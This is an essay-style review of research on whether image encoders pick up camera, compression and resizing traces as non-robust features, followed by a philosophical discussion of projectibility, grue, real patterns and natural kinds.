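Ramos and colleagues examined 47 encoders to find out whether networks retain such marks. Encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Of the 47, 24 had learned to match pictures with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does. Another 11 had learned from class labels, and 12 from pictures alone.

The researchers reprocessed ImageNet pictures, choosing at random among six JPEG settings, three degrees of sharpening and three sizes. They ran the pictures through each encoder without changing its weights and trained a linear classifier to predict the settings from the encoder's output. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for JPEG and 33% for the others. With some of the caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time on all three. The encoders trained on pictures alone generally retained the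 least information about the settings. Because the settings were random, the classifier could not infer them from a picture's subject, so traces of the processing must survive in the encoder's output, whether or not they help with recognising objects.

The camera can't be randomised after a photograph has been taken, so to study cameras the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded how they were taken. They put each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, never both. They covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

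A network could identify the manufacturer from the thin remaining border in several ways. For example, Kodak and Apple sold most of their cameras and phones in different years, so the network might detect the picture size or web processing typical of a period rather than traces of the lens or sensor. Accuracy was higher when the researchers left the pictures uncovered, which suggests that the subject of a photograph is also a clue to the camera.

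Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the traces affect object recognition. They gave each test picture the most common label among the training pictures whose encoder outputs were most similar to its own. In one arrangement, only training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture. In another, only those of the wrong classes did. For some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between the two arrangements. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

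In a third arrangement, all the training pictures had one compression setting and the test picture had another. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the settings matched. So a difference in compression does little harm by itself at these mild settings. It matters when it is linked to the class, because it makes pictures of one class look more similar to the test picture than pictures of another.

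In a last experiment, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a fairly modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and on automatic settings. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among photographs of other scenes. This was harder for every encoder when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the first. An encoder that found nearly every partner in the easier condition could fall below 85% in the harder one. The experiment comes close to the chain test in the previous section, because it changes the camera but keeps the scene the same. But photographs from phones and older cameras also differ visibly in colour and in how much of the background is in focus, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of invisible traces.

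### Measuring the link between a trace and a class

Whether a trace helps to predict labels depends on how unevenly the settings are spread over the classes. A standard measure of this is Cramér's V, which is 0 if the settings are spread identically over all classes and 1 if the link is as strong as it can be. Its formula is

V = √( χ² / (n·(k − 1)) )

where n is the number of pictures and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. To get χ², count the pictures with each combination of class and setting, subtract the count you would expect if class and setting were unrelated, square the difference, divide by the expected count, and add up the results.

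Suppose a collection has 100 cats and 100 dogs:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 60 | 40 |
| Dogs | 40 | 60 |

If class and setting were unrelated, each cell would hold 50 pictures. Each actual count differs from that by 10, which adds 10²/50 = 2 to χ², so χ² is 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. Someone who guessed "cat" for setting 1 and "dog" for setting 2 would be right for 60% of the pictures. If all the cats had setting 1 and all the dogs had setting 2, V would be 1 and the guess would always be right.

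When there are more classes than settings, a V of 1 means that the class determines the setting, but not vice versa. If a thousand equally common classes share 22 settings, each setting covers about 45 classes on average. A program that used only the setting would then be right for 2.2% of pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A network that also uses the objects could gain much more from the setting, because it might help distinguish two similar breeds of dog.

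Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, calculated V between JPEG settings and class labels. It was 0.047 in the standard thousand-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. They note that these values are low and hard to interpret, so they rely on the comparison between them. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k retained more information about processing and cameras, and these traces interfered more with object recognition.

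In a finite collection, V is above 0 even when the categories are unrelated. When there are fewer settings than classes, chance gives a V of about the square root of the ratio of classes to pictures. That is 0.03 for the standard ImageNet and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million pictures. If Stojnić and colleagues used the ordinary formula without correcting for this, removing the chance part would leave about 0.038 for ImageNet and 0.055 for ImageNet-21k. The link is still stronger in ImageNet-21k, but it is weak in both. The datasets also differ in size and number of classes, and either difference might affect how much fine detail a network retains.

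### Tying compression to classes on purpose

Stojnić and colleagues avoid this problem with a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining eleven quality levels with the two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. V was roughly equal to this probability.

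When JPEG settings were linked more strongly to the classes, the trained networks retained more information about those settings. They also retained more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although these had not been linked to the classes. Learning to use one trace apparently makes a network more sensitive to faint detail in general.

Strong links between compression and object class lowered accuracy on ImageNet's original test pictures. But when the researchers recompressed the test pictures by the same scheme as the training pictures, accuracy rose as the link strengthened. This is direct evidence that a network can use compression traces to label objects. It also shows how using these traces can look like better object recognition when the test set was processed in the same way as the training set.

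When there was no link, a network's output contained hardly any information about the JPEG settings, less than after training on the original pictures. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the original ImageNet contains a real link. They may well be right, but recompressing pictures at random could also teach a network to ignore compression, just as adding random blur does.

They also measured where in the network the trace is present. In every case, it was easy to detect after the first few layers. It then became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but easier to detect in those of a network trained with a strong link. So a network may encode a trace in its early layers and make little use of it later.

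Networks may retain information about traces even when the traces have no link to the subjects of the pictures. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures from an image generator, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. A classifier could still predict JPEG settings from the networks' output 29.9% of the time, against 17% for guessing, and resizing 61.6% of the time, against 33%. The researchers suggest that the generator had imitated traces linked to the subjects of its own training pictures. Alternatively, a network that retains fine detail to recognise fur or feathers may retain compression traces as a side effect. If so, finding a trace in a network's output is weak evidence that the trace was useful for the network's task.

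### Links that run through the photographer

People choose their equipment and settings to suit what they photograph. Stojnić and colleagues looked for such links in LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures. About 40 million of the pictures had camera information in their files. They used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and compared the camera settings across topics. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

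Photographers at a football match have to stay off the pitch, so they need a long focal length to magnify distant things. Their pictures tend to show a narrow view with a blurred background. A picture of a plot of land taken with the same lens from the same distance would have the same marks. As with the distant lions in the previous section, these marks reflect how the photographer took the picture, but they go together with the football label because photographers at a match have to work from a distance.

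We should expect some links of this kind to last longer than others. Birds move quickly and kitchens are dim, so photographers anywhere have a reason to use shorter exposures for birds than for kitchens. A preference for a certain aperture at weddings might change with fashion, and a website's compression settings can change overnight. All three could produce the same V in one collection, so measuring a link there doesn't show whether it will hold in the next.

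To test whether networks use these links, Stojnić and colleagues made three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, one drawn at random and two chosen to strengthen or weaken the association between topic and camera settings. V was 0.396 in the strengthened set, 0.255 in the random one and 0.166 in the weakened one. They trained networks on each set to match pictures with captions. The traces interfered more with recognition after training on the strengthened set, and usually less after the weakened one. The amount of camera information in the networks' output showed no such clear trend.

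Choosing pictures by topic also changes the mix of topics in the training set, so this experiment is harder to interpret than the one with recompressed pictures. The researchers report that the common topics were much the same in all three sets. Still, the network trained on the weakened set recognised objects best, which might partly reflect a more even mix of topics.

### What training changes and later correction remove

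Stojnić and colleagues tried two ways of making a network less sensitive to traces. In the first, they randomly changed the colours of training pictures, turned some grey and blurred some, so that faint detail became less reliable. In the second, they added a linear layer to a network that was already trained. They trained a classifier to predict JPEG settings from this layer's output, adjusted the layer to make the classifier fail, and repeated these two steps. They call this method adversarial because the classifier and the layer are trained towards opposite goals, but it doesn't use adversarial perturbations.

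The table gives results for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Interference is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between an arrangement where the trace favours the right answer and one where it favours a wrong answer.

| | Neither | Training changes | Later correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
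| Resizing predicted (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer predicted (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Interference from JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The two methods together removed most of the interference from JPEG and resizing, although the output still contained information about both. The correction targeted only JPEG but also reduced the influence of resizing and cameras. Stojnić and colleagues say that their methods don't sacrifice performance. For several large encoders, the correction left object recognition unchanged or slightly better, but for this network, object recognition fell by 1.7 points when they used both methods.

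The first column is the most relevant to the origin of non-robust features. Accuracy differed by only 2.7 points between JPEG settings chosen to favour the right class and settings chosen to favour the wrong ones. The difference should have been much larger if the network depended heavily on compression to recognise ImageNet's classes, so compression traces seem to play a small part in this network's ordinary performance. The researchers tested only mild compression, applied on top of any earlier processing, so the test may miss the effect of older traces.

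Stojnić and colleagues also found that the random changes during training raised accuracy on drawings of the ImageNet classes from 26.4% to 30.0%. They attribute gains like this to the network relying less on traces. But a network that has seen grey and blurred photographs should do better on black-and-white drawings anyway, so this result is weak evidence about traces.

### Recognising the dataset a picture came from

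The way pictures are collected can create both visible and invisible differences between datasets. A holiday photo website has more pictures of beaches than a shopping site, and its pictures probably also differ in size and compression. Researchers have studied these differences by training networks to classify pictures by the dataset they came from.

In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced the task of identifying which dataset an image came from, which they called "Name That Dataset". They reasoned that if datasets were unbiased samples of the visual world, it should be hard to tell them apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) reports that a simple classifier in the 2011 study did far better than chance on 12 datasets. Torralba and Efros attributed this to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing. They also found that a system trained to recognise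 cars in one dataset could do badly on the cars in another.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. Their network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they could browse as many labelled examples as they liked. As a control, Liu and He split a single dataset into three parts at random. When there were few enough training pictures, networks could memorise which part each one belonged to, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures.

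To check whether the network relied on low-level traces such as compression artifacts, Liu and He altered all the pictures before training. Accuracy was still 78.1% after strong blurring, 75.1% after adding heavy noise, and 68.4% after shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network did not rely mainly on such traces.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, isolated different kinds of information in pictures from the same three collections. They replaced each picture with a description or a simplified version and trained a new network to predict which collection it came from.

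| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of estimated distances | 73.1% |
| High frequencies only | 79.2% |
| Low frequencies only | 70.4% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The written descriptions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in visible content. Software generated them from the pictures, and a paragraph about a wedding or a company logo is unlikely to preserve much trace of JPEG settings. The outlines and distance maps are weaker evidence, because the programs that make them may work differently on small or heavily compressed pictures. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp had more digital graphics.

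In a separate check, they passed each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. This should remove many low-level traces, yet accuracy fell only to 77.4%. They concluded that traces may matter less than content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this. They point out that the three collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and that blur and noise may not remove the marks of resizing. They trained three networks to identify which collection a picture came from, then tested them on 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures were 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels square, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

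These pictures had no content, so something about their size must have affected the answer. But the network had to choose one of the three sources, and we can't infer from this how much size affects its answer when a picture also contains a beach or a logo.

In another experiment, the researchers shrank every picture to 112 pixels square before enlarging it to the usual 224, which makes the marks of the original size fainter. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of this drop may come from losing real detail, since a picture 112 pixels square has only a quarter as many pixels. They also shrank and re-enlarged each picture, then trained networks on only the difference between the result and the original. These networks were right 88–89% of the time, slightly more than with whole pictures. But besides resizing marks, the difference images contain the edges and fine texture of objects, which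 resizing damages most.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content without using the dataset names. They encoded each picture with DINOv2 and used a program to sort the pictures into three groups by similarity. The groups matched the three datasets for only 47% of pictures, and the researchers concluded that most of the apparent difference in content had disappeared.

I think this goes too far. A sorting program finds the largest differences among pictures, such as people versus landscapes, and each dataset contains both. If one dataset has 50% landscapes and another has 30%, the groups won't match the datasets, but the difference in content is real and a trained classifier can use it. The 66.1% accuracy from written descriptions shows that the datasets differ in content more than the groups suggest. Visible content and traces of picture size are therefore each enough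 to identify these sources much better than chance. The 84.7% accuracy can't be divided neatly between them, because the same picture often contains both clues.

The mark a source leaves on its images helps an ordinary classifier only if different sources supply different classes. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), for example, a network classified a set of face photographs taken in a laboratory far better than chance from a 20-by-20-pixel patch in the top left corner, which showed none of the face. The background or lighting must have differed from one person's photographs to the next. Large web collections mix sources within each class, so such a strong link between source and class is less likely there. The low values of V for ImageNet are consistent with this.

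### Whether perturbations act on these traces

A compression trace can probably meet the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature. In the recompressed versions of ImageNet where the JPEG setting is strongly correlated with the class, recompressing a picture with another class's setting would make the trace indicate that other class while leaving the picture looking the same. At the quality levels in that experiment, this should change most pixels by a few brightness steps, although some pixels near sharp edges might change by more than the common limit of 8.

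Neither Ramos and colleagues nor Stojnić and colleagues attacked their networks with adversarial perturbations. Their experiments show that networks encode traces and can use them to label objects, but not that the perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers work by altering those traces. A search found no experiments that test this directly.

Work on defences against attacks offers some indirect evidence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) notes that most training pictures have been through JPEG compression, and that a perturbed picture probably no longer looks as if it has. Recompressing perturbed pictures often restored the correct label if the perturbation was small, but not if it was larger. We would expect this whether the perturbations had imitated another class's compression traces or its fine fur, because JPEG rounds away faint detail of any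 origin.

Compression doesn't always protect a network from adversarial attacks. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that attacks of the same size succeed more often when the attacker perturbs a picture after it is compressed. The paper's proposed explanation is that compression moves pictures closer to the point at which the network's answer changes. This could happen because compression removes some of the evidence for the right class, regardless of what the perturbation alters.

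Other work has looked at the camera's own processing. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) proposed removing a perturbation by converting the picture back into an estimate of the sensor's raw measurements and processing these again. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes perturbations designed to fool a classifier when the picture passes through one camera's processing but not another's. This difference may arise only because one camera's processing preserves the harmful pattern and the other's smooths it away, in which case it would not be evidence about whether the pattern resembles a trace.

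The small size of the pictures is one reason to doubt that JPEG traces explain the best-known results. The relabelling experiments worked on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Shrinking a 320-pixel-wide photograph to that size would reduce each 8-pixel JPEG block to less than one pixel and average out most of the pattern inside it. Resizing could leave its own marks, since the originals probably differed in size. ImageNet's larger pictures have more room for compression traces.

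The recompressed versions of ImageNet would allow a direct test of whether perturbations can change a network's prediction by altering compression traces. Researchers could train one network on pictures whose JPEG settings are tied to their classes and another on pictures with random settings. They would perturb test pictures to make each network choose a particular class, then use a separate program to estimate the JPEG settings of the results. If perturbations can work this way, the estimates should move towards the setting assigned to the target class for the first network but not for the second.

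Even a positive result would be about a link much stronger than the natural one. To learn about ordinary pictures, researchers could make the same comparison on the original ImageNet, using the classes whose JPEG settings differ most. They could also repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment after balancing picture size and compression across the classes. If the new network learned much less from the balanced pictures, differences in size and compression would account for part of its original success. If it learned about as much, the explanation would have to be the scenes, the choice of pictures, or traces that the balancing missed.

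## Whether successful prediction shows that a property is real

Suppose researchers ran the balanced experiment and the new network still learned to label ordinary photographs from faint patterns. Many people would conclude that it had found something real. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The feature predicts the labels of images that the network has never seen.
2. A feature that predicts unseen cases is projectible, which means that the cases examined so far are good evidence about the rest.
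3. A projectible feature is real.
4. So the feature is real.

The relabelling experiments support the first premise, as long as the unseen images come from the same source as the training images. The other two premises are general claims about evidence and reality that philosophers were debating long before image classifiers existed.

### Green and grue

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a predicate can fit every case examined so far and still be a bad guide to the next one. He invented the word "grue", which applies to anything examined before some future date, say the start of 2030, if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so these emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second predicts that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be blue.

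Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions one. Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman concluded that "green" is better only because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since our choice of words might be a historical accident.

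*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment does not solve the problem. *Goodman's Paradox* describes imaginary cases in which background knowledge makes it reasonable to project "grue" and not "green". For example, a town might issue green parking permits this year and announce that next year's will be blue. Even if every permit you had seen was green, it would be reasonable to expect next year's to be blue.

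The second premise of the argument is therefore false as it stands. Every prediction that an emerald would be "grue" has been correct so far, but that gives us no reason to expect blue emeralds.

### An image version of grue

Suppose the world's cameras are divided into two groups, and all the training and test pictures come from the first. A picture is a "dat" if it shows a dog and comes from the first group, or shows a cat and comes from the second. In the test set, every dog picture is a dat and no cat picture is. A network that detected dats would therefore get the same test score as one that detected dogs, but it would label dogs as cats and cats as dogs in pictures from the second group.

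"Dat" is as contrived as "grue", but an ordinary feature can behave the same way. Suppose people photograph most dogs outdoors and most cats indoors. Cameras in the first group sharpen bright outdoor pictures more, because these have little noise for sharpening to exaggerate. Cameras in the second group sharpen dim indoor pictures more, to make up for detail lost in noise reduction. Strong sharpening then correlates with dogs in the first group and with cats in the second.

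| | Dog, group 1 | Cat, group 1 | Dog, group 2 | Cat, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a dog | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is a dat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strongly sharpened, in most cases | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Suppose measurement B is right for 98% of pictures from the first group. If B measures fur, it will also be right for about 98% of pictures from the second group. If it measures sharpening and the link is fully reversed there, it will be right for only 2%. To see how a test result should affect our opinion about which of these B measures, we can use Bayes' rule:

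P(fur | result) / P(sharpening | result) = [P(result | fur) / P(result | sharpening)] × [P(fur) / P(sharpening)]

When all the test pictures come from the first group, each possible result is equally probable under both hypotheses. The fraction in the first square brackets is therefore 1, and we should be as undecided after the test as before it, however many pictures we use.

A few pictures from the second group would settle the question, but only if someone scored them separately. If they make up 100 of 10,000 test pictures, the overall score is 98% for fur and about 97% for sharpening, a difference that is easy to miss. On those 100 pictures alone, the score is 98% for fur and 2% for sharpening.

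Nakkiran described a twin of average brightness that has the same structure as the sharpening feature. The twin fails only on pictures the source never produces, whereas the sharpening feature fails on normal photographs from other people's cameras.

Buckner also compares grue to another kind of feature, which Goh described, that mixes a useful robust measurement with a useless fragile one. He calls such mixtures gerrymandered and says that we could always replace them with a more reliable feature that predicts at least as well. That is a good reason to reject them, but it makes them unlike grue, because no existing data favour the claim that emeralds are green over the claim that they are grue. In the earlier example, existing data show that the mixture is worse, since its usefulness was 0.58 and that of its robust part was 0.71.

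This example doesn't show that networks have learned features like sharpening. The same doubt applies to visible features, because the test set doesn't rule out a group of cameras whose photos show cats with floppy ears. We dismiss this possibility because we know that dogs inherit the shape of their ears and that cameras don't add ears to cats. We have no comparable knowledge about most non-robust features, because nobody has established what they measure.

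### Evolved similarity

In *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine (1969) proposed that a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of a kind. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. But this helps only if our sense of similarity is a good guide to nature. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine explains why it often is. Animals are born with a sense of similarity, and to the extent that it leads to successful expectations, it is presumably a product of natural selection.

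Quine thought that science should move beyond this inborn sense of similarity. As people learn, they revise their ideas of what is alike and eventually use standards based on scientific theory. For example, a whale looks more like a shark than like a bat, but biologists group it with the bat because the two are more closely related. Quine wrote that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", and according to *Simple Colours*, most philosophers would agree with at least the second half.

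Buckner applies both parts of Quine's view to features that people cannot see. Evolution did not equip us to notice these features, so we lack the usual reason to trust them. But Quine's argument doesn't rule out that they are projectible. If scientists could predict and control more by using them, a follower of Quine should welcome them, and neural networks would give science a starting point besides human perception.

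Buckner's example is protein folding, where the network-based system AlphaFold outperformed earlier models the first time it entered the field's main competition. He speculates that such systems may rely on complex patterns that span the whole protein chain and that people cannot grasp. If so, patterns beyond human understanding can be scientifically valuable. However, protein folding is only loosely comparable to photographs, because a protein's list of amino acids has not been through a lens or a compression program, so the measuring process has fewer ways to create a misleading pattern.

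Buckner also assumes that non-robust features are by definition ones that people cannot understand. The 2019 formulas don't require this, so his argument applies only to those that people cannot understand.

Quine's account suggests a reason to be more cautious about a network's features than about our own. Human vision evolved over a very long time in changing light, weather and surroundings, and an ancestor whose sense of similarity failed whenever the light changed would have been at a disadvantage. A classifier's features may have been shown to work on only one collection of photographs. Researchers can reduce this difference in track record by testing the features on photographs of many kinds of scenes, taken with many kinds of cameras.

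### From projectible to real

A reliable sign of something need not be a property of that thing. This is an objection to the third premise, that a feature is real if it passes all those tests and we have good reason to expect it to keep predicting.

Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else while he was in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. The aura was a real event in his visual system, set off by the light, but no one would call it a property of the forest.

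Buckner suggests that we can often settle such questions by intervening. For example, medicine that stopped the aura would not change the forest. If changing a feature does change the thing we are studying, that is strong evidence that the feature is not just a by-product of how we observe it.

For photographs, this test has to change the property in the scene that the feature supposedly measures. Editing the picture, for example by erasing a dog's ears, doesn't change the scene. If B measures the fine structure of fur, trimming the dog and photographing it again with the same camera and settings should change B. This is a version of the scene test.

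The third premise leaves out whether the feature is a property of the image or of the scene. Any feature of an image is real in the sense that the image file has it. The argument is interesting only if it shows that the scene has a corresponding property, and successful prediction doesn't show that.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more generous idea of what is real. He printed six rectangles of 900 dots each, all made by one program. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and added random noise, more to some rectangles than to others. Five black bars are visible through the noise in all but one of the rectangles, which has too much noise for the bars to be seen.

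Listing every dot in a rectangle of 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars with little noise, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer. By Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit-by-bit list, even if nobody ever finds it. He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that people cannot, and that those patterns would have been there all along.

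Manolo Martínez and a co-author based a related criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one piece of data from another. The criterion suits image classification because we can ask how much a feature shortens the description of the labels for someone who already has the pictures.

With two equally common classes, listing the labels of 10,000 pictures takes 10,000 bits. If measurement B is right for 98% of them, we can use B's answers and list only the corrections. The cost per picture is then about

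−0.98·log₂(0.98) − 0.02·log₂(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

or about 1,400 bits altogether, a saving of about 8,600. But we also have to describe how to calculate B. If B is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and each weight takes 8 bits, that adds about 24,600 bits. Using B therefore makes the description longer for 10,000 pictures, but shorter for more than about 29,000. A network with ten million such weights and the same accuracy would need about 93 million pictures, unless someone found a shorter way to describe what it does.

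Besides accuracy, Dennett's criterion requires that a feature shorten the description of the labels by more than the length of its own description. This rules out a network that has only memorised its training labels, because its weights would take at least as much space as the labels. A feature that keeps predicting better than chance will meet the requirement once there are enough pictures. Given how well the networks trained on relabelled pictures did, useful non-robust features are probably real patterns in Dennett's sense.

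However, non-robust features are patterns in the data, which consist of files and labels. Dennett's criterion for a real pattern does not depend on how the pattern was produced. The same program made all six of his rectangles, but the sixth has no real pattern of bars, because describing it in terms of bars saves no bits. Conversely, B saves the same number of bits whether it measures fur, compression or sharpness.

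Dennett also describes two people who bet on what comes next in the same series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors as noise, while Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones calls noise and makes fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real. A person who recognises dogs by their ears is like Jones, and a network that also uses faint detail is like Brown. On this view, robust and non-robust features can both be real, and which to use depends on how much errors matter and how much effort each pattern takes. But Brown's advantage lasts only as long as the series continues in the same way, and predictions based on sharpening will fail if the pictures start coming from the second group of cameras.

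Critics object that this makes too many patterns real, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a dataset into pattern and noise. Preferring the shortest description helps, but its length depends on the language. "Dog" takes fewer words to define than "dat" in English, but more in a language that has single words for dats and for their opposite. Preferring short descriptions also wouldn't count against sharpening, which can be described briefly in any language that engineers use.

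### Natural kinds

Other philosophers have explained successful prediction by natural kinds, groupings such as gold or dogs whose members share many properties for a reason. Richard Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) begins with a problem in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's work. Suppose every sample of some metal has dissolved in a certain acid because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think it has a similar structure. If we group metals arbitrarily, we have no such reason.

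The same reasoning applies to image features. If B has indicated dogs because of the structure of their fur, we should expect it to keep working where cameras record fur the same way. If it has indicated dogs because of one website's software, we should expect it to work only for pictures from that website, and only while the site keeps the same software and mix of animals. Boyd argues that scientists must rely on what they already know about such causes to judge which properties are projectible. That would also explain why we prefer "dog" to "dat", since nothing we know about cameras suggests that changing the camera turns a dog into a cat.

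Boyd holds that a kind that is important in explanation or prediction must be defined by properties that belong together because of the causal structure of the world, and that we discover these properties by investigation. To show that a non-robust feature marks such a kind, researchers would need to find the cause that links it to the label, and they would have reason to look for other properties that go with it. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that white things have nothing in common except their whiteness and what follows from it, whereas animals seem to have endless properties in common. A feature that measured fur might also help to predict a dog's breed, age or coat care, but a feature that predicts only the label, and only in one collection of images, is more like whiteness.

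Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use in training without labels. This is some evidence that the features are thin in this way, but it is weak, because the test may have put them at a disadvantage and did not cover breed or age.

Meeting Boyd's requirement still does not guarantee that a feature picks out a property of the scene. Pictures from one website may share a size, a compression setting and a way of storing colour because the same software processed them. These properties form a cluster with a common cause, so a feature could pick out a real kind of file that has nothing to do with kinds of animals. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher whom Buckner cites on natural kinds, developed a theory of historical kinds, whose members are alike because of copying or a shared origin. Both dogs and the website's pictures would count, since dogs are alike partly because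 they inherited copies of the same genes, and the pictures are alike because copies of the same program processed them. Beyond accurate prediction, Millikan's account requires a history that explains why the pictures share the feature, and for a claim about dogs, the dogs must be part of that history.

Ian Hacking objected to extending the idea of natural kinds this far. He argued that when people create a category, their use of it can change the things in it. Photographs could change in this way if camera software recognised pets and sharpened their fur to please owners. The software's classifications would then help create the pattern that later classifiers detect. Boyd replies that social categories can still be defined by causes that we have to discover. The pet pattern would be a good example. It would support reliable predictions about pictures from those cameras, but it would partly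 track the manufacturers' ideas about pets.

### Features that people cannot see

Buckner uses animal colour vision to answer a simpler objection to the argument, that people should be able to see any property of an ordinary scene. Some animals have four kinds of colour receptor in their eyes, while most people have three. Some birds have patches of plumage that look dull to us but stand out to other birds, and these patches may explain why a mating display succeeds. Buckner concludes that the extra colours are real patterns in the plumage even though most people cannot perceive them.

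A property can be real even if people can't see it. For example, two feathers can reflect the same amounts of red, green and blue light while one reflects more ultraviolet. A person sees no difference, but a bird with an ultraviolet receptor does, and an instrument can confirm the difference by measuring the ultraviolet light directly. For a non-robust feature, researchers usually have only the network's response, with no separate instrument to show what in the scene it responds to.

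The comparison is also imperfect because a bird's fourth receptor takes in light that our eyes miss, whereas a network works from the same file that a person sees on a screen. If the camera did not record ultraviolet light, the network can't use it. The network's advantage is that it receives exact numbers, so it can use a difference between brightness 120 and 121 that no one would notice, and can add up thousands of such differences. But some of those differences may come from the file's compression rather than from the scene.

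Buckner admits that the example does not clearly separate properties of things from properties that depend on the observer. If we want to say that the pattern is in the feather, it is safer to identify the pattern with the proportion of ultraviolet light that the feather reflects than with the colours that a bird experiences, because those colours depend on the bird's eyes and brain.

The line between what people can and cannot see is also less sharp than the objection assumes. In *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that misled people who had only a short time to look. People often mistook one perturbed picture of a cat for a dog, for example. Whether a pattern affects human judgment can therefore depend on how long people look and how the perturbation was made.

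This result makes it less likely that the perturbations exploit only a peculiarity of artificial networks, since they also affected people, whose visual system is very different. But the perturbations were designed to have this effect, and the viewers were hurried. The result doesn't show that people are sensitive to the patterns in ordinary perturbations, or that the people and the networks made their mistakes for the same reason. A change that slightly lengthens the outline of a cat's face, for example, could mislead a person by altering the shape and a network by altering the texture.

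In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images made by several methods, many of them meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labelled as objects. Participants chose from a list the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture which things look alike to people but have never learned to distinguish what something looks like from what it is, as people do when they see a cloud that looks like a dog.

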